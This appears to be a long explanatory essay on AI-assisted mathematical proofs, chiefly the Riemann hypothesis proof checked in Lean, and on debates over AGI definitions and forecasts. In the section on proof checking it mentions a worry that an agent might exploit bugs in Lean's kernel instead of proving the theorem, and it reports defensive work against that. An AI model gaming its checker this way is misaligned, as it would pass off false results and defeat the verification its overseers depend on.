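Whole numbers have no derivatives, so this trick fails for the original problem. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a toy setting, and he directed the work towards a similar setting for the primes. The substitute was a chain of "theta lifts", transformations that each imitate multiplicity. Claude suggested the length of the chain, which was √X links for a weighted count of primes up to X, or a thousand links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge says that Claude made dozens of contributions like this and "far outpaced" him near the end.

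This account is limited evidence because it comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes the model. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge admits that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his description of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere*, citing the Washington Post, reports that it was unclear how much each of the two contributed or how much computing power they used.

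Nobody has published a run in which the same model worked on the Riemann hypothesis without Alpöge. The closest is from August, when Anthropic reported that Claude, asked to settle the hypothesis, had produced a related result about the zeta function as a by-product. The hypothesis was then "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago", according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. Either the model improved a great deal by November or the human guidance mattered, and probably both. Steven Strogatz of Cornell, in a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared Alpöge and the model to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

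### What the proof checker verified

Alpöge released about 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, instead of a conventional paper. He said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, which is too long for anyone to read. A small program called the kernel can check the code, because it only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. For instance, given "A" and "A implies B", it accepts "B". The kernel is useful for checking a language model's work because it does not estimate whether an argument sounds plausible.

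A proof can pass Lean's kernel and still be worthless if its definitions are wrong. If the code had defined the zeta function as a function that is never zero, for example, the statement about its zeros would be true but trivial. Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean", according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which answers all four. Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.

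| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | It was already part of Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools found an exact match with Mathlib's version |
| Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers all accepted the exported proof |

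Neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote the formal statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it the year before. In ordinary notation it is

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = 1/2

Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers, and that some people worried an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had never seen an agent try this without being asked to, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem as long as standard set theory is consistent.

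Andrew Sutherland of MIT also tested for hidden assumptions and found that the five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The five include a version of the hypothesis for a larger family called Dirichlet L-functions, though not for every function mathematicians would like it to cover. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* adds that con-leche took about three minutes and another checker, nanoda, took about 28. In a third program, five of the 175,187 files exceeded a computation limit at first but passed once Sutherland raised it.

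Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann* recounts how a physics graduate student claimed that the code does not prove the hypothesis, and how that claim spread widely online. The comparison with Mathlib's statement is direct evidence against the claim. There is very little doubt that the theorem is true and that the code proves it.

The code has since shrunk to about 76,000 lines, which is still 1,500 pages at 50 lines a page. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) credits the reduction to Luke Sernau and collaborators, while Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, says Anthropic did it with Claude. Human review has barely begun. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has circulated a draft explanation, but the proof has not been peer reviewed. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which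 offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Some critics think the missing explanation is more than a delay. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share and learn from, and that the AI proofs are not. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof one does not fully understand. These are serious objections to calling the work finished mathematics, but they do not count against the system's ability, because an argument that nobody has understood can still be correct.

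### Other results and how far they have been checked

The Riemann proof followed several months of other announcements. In July Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomials, and several independent mathematicians confirmed the result, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In September OpenAI announced that a model had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can "blow up", meaning that they give infinite speeds. Scientific American reported that Lean had certified the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge were using, but OpenAI denied this.

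On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The total is therefore a count of claimed results, and the share that Lean has accepted is a firmer figure. Neither figure gives the model's success rate unless we also know how many problems it tried. The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence because people named it as a test for AI decades in advance, so nobody could have chosen it afterwards for having turned out to be easy.

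In November both companies claimed a result about the difficulty of computing polynomials. The determinant of a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. The formulas differ only in a sign, but for a table with 30 rows and 30 columns the determinant takes roughly 30³, or 27,000, operations, while the best general method for the permanent takes about 30 billion. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method can close this gap, or in technical terms that the classes VP and VNP are different.

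Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof on 23 November that Lean had accepted. But according to VentureBeat, Anthropic's paper, which Claude wrote, acknowledged that "only" AI readers had judged whether the formal statements match the mathematical claims. Lean's kernel cannot check this match, which is the subject of Buzzard's first question. For the Riemann hypothesis, human experts had already settled whether the formal statement was correct. Anthropic's claim therefore had weaker support when it appeared, even though Lean had checked the steps of both proofs.

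### Recombination and the creative leap

If "recombining training data" means reproducing known proofs with small changes, the Riemann proof refutes the claim, because no proof was known. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had shared an unfinished proof with colleagues some months earlier, but Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, says the draft of more than 900 pages takes a completely different approach.

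The claim that language models only recombine existing concepts can't be refuted if any use of existing concepts counts as recombination. It then also applies to every mathematician, since all proofs are built from earlier definitions and rules of logic. Most of the work in a proof is finding the right combination, since 100 known techniques give 10²⁰ possible sequences of ten.

A more useful version of the claim is that models can connect existing ideas but cannot produce new ones. The evidence on this is mixed. In October, an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that keeps the zeros at least a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says this proof used many things "that people had toyed with" but had never put together. At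 first glance, he found the ideas in the full Riemann proof completely different, but Alpöge himself calls that proof's argument a descendant of Stepanov's.

Terence Tao of UCLA had said in March that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. A new connection would be the most valuable kind of recombination. Mathematicians won't know which of the two the proof contains until they understand it, so the lack of human review matters here.

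Demis Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein test" that would require more than proving a known conjecture. Developers would train a model only on material from before a date early in the twentieth century, then see whether it could arrive at Einstein's theory of relativity. Accounts of the proposal disagree on the date, which determines how much the model would have to discover. With a cutoff before 1905, it would have to discover special relativity, in which measurements of time and distance depend on motion. With a cutoff in 1911, the training data could include that theory and Einstein's 1907 idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same inside a closed box. The model would then have to discover only general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

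The test would be hard to run fairly. A modern footnote in a scanned book could reveal the answer, and so could prompts written by people who know it. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than the tens of trillions of tokens used to train current models, and a model might fail because it was weak in general. Success would be impressive, though, and physicists could recognise it, since general relativity explains why Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, a discrepancy astronomers had known about for half a century by 1911.

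Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models lack the creative leap behind such a theory. He thinks they cannot arrive at the assumptions themselves, which is different from working out the consequences of assumptions they are given. The Riemann proof is not a clean counterexample, since Alpöge chose the framework and the theorem was fixed in advance. But by Alpöge's account, Claude's suggestion of √X was a guess that surprised a specialist. If more such guesses turn out to have come from the model, Zahavy will have to base his position on the difference between leaps within mathematics and leaps from observation to theory.

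### What a checker contributes

A checker turns many unreliable attempts into one reliable result. If a model finds a correct proof once in 10,000 tries, the chance that at least one of N tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ᴺ

With 50,000 tries, the chance of at least one correct answer is over 99 per cent, and the kernel identifies any that are correct. If the same model is instead paired with a judge who accepts every correct answer but also 1 per cent of the wrong ones, the judge will accept on average 5 correct answers and about 500 wrong ones. Only about one in a hundred accepted answers is then right.

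The same check keeps errors from compounding over a long argument. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an undetected mistake, the chance that 17.4 million lines were all correct would be about three in 100 million. When a model writes Lean, the checker immediately flags a failed step, and the model can try another. A proof checker also helps with training, because reinforcement learning requires a grader, and the checker is fast, uses little compute and is very hard to fool.

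Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, worked with GPT-6 Astra on a quantum theory of gravity and posted an 83-page paper on 25 November. VentureBeat describes the work as unverified and actively contested. The proof checker Lean could in principle check the paper's mathematics, but experiments would have to test whether the theory describes nature. On a related problem, defining the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of points, GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof work with support from Lean. Nathaniel Craig, the physicist who supplied the strategy, calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".

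In law, management or fiction, there may be no agreed criterion for judging results. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Reasoning learned on mathematics can help with other subjects, and software has tests that catch many errors, but success at proofs does not show how far skills transfer. That has to be tested. Mowshowitz, who expects rapid progress, wrote in the week after the Riemann proof that AI remains remarkably bad at writing. One reader's taste is weak evidence, but better evidence is hard to find without an agreed criterion for good writing.

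### Long tasks and research

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how much work a system can do without help. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then fits a curve to a model's results to estimate the task length at which the model has a 50 per cent success rate. It put this horizon at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't measure the newest models precisely. A correction in March had already lowered the values for some recent models by up to 20 per cent.

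A model with a horizon of 16 hours fails half of the tasks of that length, so it cannot be trusted with two days' work. Horizons for 80 per cent reliability are much shorter. In METR's first results, from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour at 50 per cent and about 15 minutes at 80 per cent. Under Ord's half-life model, which gives a slightly smaller gap, a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would correspond to about five hours at 80 per cent. An employer can run the model again if a test can distinguish good results from bad ones, but an agent that fails half the time may save very little if somebody has to check its work by hand.

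OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's figures from its own research, reported by Help Net Security, a person still had to intervene in more than half of the system's successful tasks in the range of four to eight hours. The figures do not show how large the interventions were, and a researcher who spends five minutes correcting the system may still save most of a day.

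Kirgis and colleagues tested a more open kind of research in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome. Two cases are very few, and these models are older than those behind the autumn's proofs, but the pattern fits what the argument about checkers predicts. An agent can see whether its code runs and keep trying until it does, but the agents in this experiment had no way to check whether they had found something worth publishing.

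Newer models have not clearly closed this gap. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3 in November. In *AI #197*, however, Mowshowitz judged it more intelligent but in many ways less useful, and he kept doing most of his work with Claude Opus 5.5.

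## What researchers say is still missing

Demis Hassabis calls this unevenness "jagged intelligence". A model can solve gold-medal problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and still get elementary mathematics wrong if someone words the question in a certain way. In April 2026 he told Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, that current systems still lacked continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory and consistency, and that he thought AGI would need all of them (StationLM's transcript, *How to Build the Future*, 2026).

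### Five lists

Hassabis agreed with his interviewer that developers were holding memory together with "duct tape" by putting everything into the context window. If a system simply records live video, a million tokens last only about 20 minutes. Even with a much larger window, the system would still have to find what matters for the decision at hand. In an interview with Big Technology, he said he would prefer a memory that stores only what is important, as he thinks the brain does.

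Hassabis's example of inconsistency comes from playing chess against Gemini and reading its reasoning. The model sometimes identifies a move as a blunder, fails to find a better one and plays the blunder anyway. Hassabis thought one or two tweaks might fix this. He was confident that pretraining, reinforcement learning and chains of thought would be part of the final AGI design, and saw about a 50 per cent chance that AGI would also need one or two big new ideas.

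Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, described a deeper problem to Patel in November 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever*), saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He gave the example of a model that fixes a bug but introduces a second one, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second.

Sutskever compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. He thought another student, who practises for 100 hours and also does very well, would probably have the better career. Models are like the first student because companies train them on every contest problem they can find and then generate more. He suspects developers also take ideas for training tasks from the published tests, which would raise scores faster than usefulness.

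Sutskever also argues that evolution doesn't fully explain why people learn quickly. It may explain seeing and walking, but mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have shaped anyone for them. People still learn both from far less material than models need, so he infers that they have a better learning method. He has ideas about what it is but declined to describe them because of competition between companies. Outsiders therefore can't assess them, although investors have put $3 billion into his company.

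Sutskever expected existing methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements but that "something important" will still be missing. The clarified claim is harder to refute because it is consistent with almost any progress short of AGI.

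Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave Patel a more practical list in *Andrej Karpathy* (October 2025). He said agents lacked continual learning, were not multimodal enough and could not use a computer properly. People seem to turn the day's experience into lasting memory while they sleep, and he noted that models have no equivalent step.

Karpathy also complained that models memorise too much. When he was writing nanochat, a small imitation of ChatGPT, coding models kept trying to insert a standard component for synchronising processors, even though he had deliberately written his own. He would like to remove much of what models have memorised and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods.

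His point about computer use is now the most out of date. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman claimed that the model could fill in forms and work through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

Yann LeCun gave an older list in a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He named four features of intelligent behaviour: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning, and planning. He said language models had none of them, or had them only in a very primitive form. OpenAI released its first reasoning model six months later, so his claim about reasoning needs to be tested again.

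Gary Marcus answered the claims about Astra in September 2026 with a ten-point definition of AGI. According to Business Today (2026), he said Astra met only one or two of the points. The ten points come from a bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. An AI system would have to be able to:

- follow a new film and know when to laugh
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
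- write biographies without inventing facts
- master the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

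In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of a set of tasks by the end of that year. If AI falls short, Brundage gives $20,000 to charity, and if it succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000. With these stakes, Brundage avoids an expected loss only if AI's chance of success is at least about 91 per cent.

Marcus and Brundage's list is a poor definition of AGI because its tasks come from two essays with different standards, one on criteria for AGI and the other on matching leading humans. One reader objected in a comment that hardly anyone can write a Pulitzer-calibre book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery. A system with exactly the abilities of an ordinary educated adult would fail those two tasks and the screenplay, so it could pass at most seven and Brundage would still lose. The definition that Marcus wrote with Hendrycks and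 colleagues is less demanding than the list.

### Where the lists agree

| Missing ability | Hassabis | Sutskever | Karpathy | LeCun | Marcus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and remembering after training | yes | yes | yes | yes | | 4 |
| Reliability | yes | yes | | | yes | 3 |
| Coping with unfamiliar problems | | yes | yes | | yes | 3 |
| Understanding more than text | | | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
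| Long-range reasoning and planning | yes | | | yes | | 2 |
| Original scientific or creative work | yes | | | | yes | 2 |

The totals depend on how one groups the answers. LeCun asked for persistent memory, not continual learning, and if the two had separate rows, the top score would be three. The answers are also not independent, since Sutskever and Karpathy both raised continual learning with Patel, who had argued for months that it was important. Sutskever acknowledged this in the interview. But Hassabis named it too, and the gap is not only a matter of opinion, because commercial models do keep their weights frozen in use.

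Only Marcus turned his criticisms into tasks with a deadline. The next table lists suggested results that could test each criticism.

| Missing ability | A result that would count | Where its proponents expect it to come from |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and remembering after training | After six months in one job, a system handles new cases much better than a fresh copy does and has kept its old skills | Hassabis: scaling or a new idea, with about even odds. Karpathy: an added step that trains the day's lessons into a small set of weights. Sutskever: a new way of training. LeCun: a different architecture |
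| Reliability | Rewording a problem makes a system fail no more often than a competent person | Hassabis: perhaps small changes to how models reason. Sutskever: better generalisation. Marcus: neural networks combined with explicit rules and symbols |
| Coping with unfamiliar problems | A system learns a new skill with as little practice as a person and can use it in related work | Sutskever: a new way of training. Karpathy: a model with less memorised knowledge. Marcus: the same combination |
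| Understanding more than text | A robot learns an unfamiliar household job in about as many attempts as a person | Karpathy: further work on current networks. LeCun: a different architecture. Marcus: the same combination |
| Long-range reasoning and planning | A system finishes a project of several weeks alone and changes its plan when circumstances change | Hassabis: scaling, perhaps with search methods from DeepMind's game-playing programs. LeCun: a different architecture |
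| Original scientific or creative work | Experts who do not know the author rate a new theory or novel as highly as the best human work | Hassabis: no separate prediction. Marcus: the same combination |

None of the five expects AGI to come from enlarging the same model alone. Hassabis comes closest, giving even odds that incremental improvements to existing techniques will be enough. Karpathy expects the leading systems of 2035 to still be giant neural networks trained by gradient descent. LeCun and Marcus want a different design. Sutskever is hard to place because he has not said what his method is.

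Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the third row. With OpenAI's memory settings, it learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the human baseline, which is hard to reconcile with "dramatically worse than people". But the games are simple, and Sutskever's main complaint was that skill in one area does not carry over to others, which cannot be tested with a single kind of task.

### What the surveys asked

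The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in March 2025. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76 per cent of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Because the question was only about scaling up current approaches, people who think language models need one more good idea could give the same answer as people who think they are a dead end. Critics still often cite the result as proof that three quarters of experts reject language models as a path to AGI.

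Since the AAAI survey, companies have greatly expanded reinforcement learning and built much more capable harnesses, so the methods that produced Astra are not quite the "current approaches" of that time. Astra's success therefore doesn't show that the respondents were wrong, and their answers are not a forecast about today's methods.

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or at leading conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. It gave the same chance that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view.

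The forecasts are also unstable. A year earlier, before ChatGPT came out, the same question about tasks had produced a date of 2060, so the answer changed by 13 years in one year. The 2023 survey predates all the reasoning models, and its dates are now mostly of historical interest.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most recent of the three in April and May 2026, questioning its standing panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. It counted a system as AGI only if the system did better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' two answers together imply a chance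 of roughly 40 per cent by 2050.

These answers came before Astra and the autumn's mathematical proofs. The Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to expect earlier dates from the next round. However, a system could exceed every benchmark forecast and still fail in one of the many occupations the definition covers.

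### Declarations that AGI has arrived

Brockman told reporters "I think we're there" but left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Online, he wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". No test of Astra could refute that claim, because it allows the AGI to be a model not yet released.

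On 6 September Jensen Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived" and promised 400,000 more processors. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) contrasts this with a same-day call for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Huang had made a similar declaration in March, Fortune (2026) reported.

Marcus called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" and asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. He does, since Nvidia sells the chips OpenAI used to train Astra, and TechSpot (2026) comments that he sounds as if he is just trying to sell more of them. Critics also have interests: Marcus has a public bet and a long record of scepticism to defend, and LeCun and Sutskever each run a company that depends on current methods falling short. An incentive is a good reason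 to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that a claim is false. People with no obvious product to sell have also argued that AGI is here, including in a *Nature* essay to which Marcus and two colleagues replied.

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was very confident that Astra would fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. His prediction is useful because anyone with access to the model can test it. Finding such a failure would refute the claim that Astra matches people at everything. It would not settle whether Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which does not require matching people at everything.

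Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to the definitions of AGI. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools and memory. On the public evidence, she does not think Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it against. But the lack of a stable definition is a reason to withhold judgement, and it counts against a confident "no" as much as against Brockman's "yes". Sam Altman, Brockman's chief executive at OpenAI, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

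*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the business consultancy Forrester, accepts the claim that AGI has arrived, but only at a low level of ability. It criticises Huang for not defining AGI and Marcus for setting requirements closer to superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's. It agrees with the reader who commented on the bet about Marcus's requirements.

Investors are another source of opinion, and they lose money when they are wrong. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, argues that the best place to look is interest rates after inflation. If people expected to be much richer in a few years, they would save less and borrow more now, which would push rates up. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, explains Halperin's rule of thumb that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to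 the rate. Annual growth of 10 per cent would therefore mean rates of nearly 10 per cent.

Rates have risen by three or four points since 2021. Halperin attributes part of this rise to spending on data centres, but Astra's release added little. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US government bond yields fell slightly, on average, around major model releases. This is fairly good evidence that investors do not expect explosive growth soon. It is weaker evidence about whether AGI exists, because a system could match a typical adult at most mental tasks and still take years to change the economy.

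### Shorter forecasts and earlier mistakes

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents that can work like an employee or intern | In about ten years |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person | In 5 to 20 years |
| Hassabis | December 2025 | AGI | In 5 to 10 years |
| Hassabis | April 2026 | AGI | Around 2030 |
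| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | In 2 to 3 years |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65 per cent chance before 2028 |

Hassabis's earliest date for human-level AI moved from 2030 to 2028 in ten months. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) attributes part of his growing confidence to progress with agents. It also repeats his April list of unsolved problems, none of which he has since declared solved. The shorter forecast fits that list only if he now expects the remaining problems to be solved quickly. He has also acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, so his public statements may not be a neutral report of his beliefs.

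Legg had earlier given minimal AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2028. His forecast is closer to Hassabis's than it looks, because minimal AGI is an easier target than a system that could pass Hassabis's Einstein test.

Karpathy based his forecast on intuition. He has watched predictions in the field for about 15 years, thinks the remaining problems are difficult but solvable, and said that "it just feels like a decade to me". Few of the other forecasts include a calculation that readers can check.

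Experts have underestimated AI's progress, but they have also expected some changes too soon. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Radiologists are still in demand. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, but the software industry as a whole did not reach that level in time. Both may have been roughly right about what AI could do on a narrow task but wrong about how soon it could take over the surrounding work.

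Forecasters have often made the opposite mistake, underestimating AI progress, on tests that have clear answers. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results in July 2025. This pattern suggests shorter timelines for anything a computer can grade and longer ones for whole jobs, so forecasts of AGI should depend on which of the two the forecaster means.

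Legg's forecast and Marcus's bet with Brundage both run to the end of 2027, but both could take longer to settle. Marcus and Brundage have a panel of judges to decide which tasks AI has completed. In Legg's test, experts spend months searching for a weakness, so if a system first passed the ordinary tasks in December 2027, nobody would know until well into 2028 whether it had been minimal AGI.
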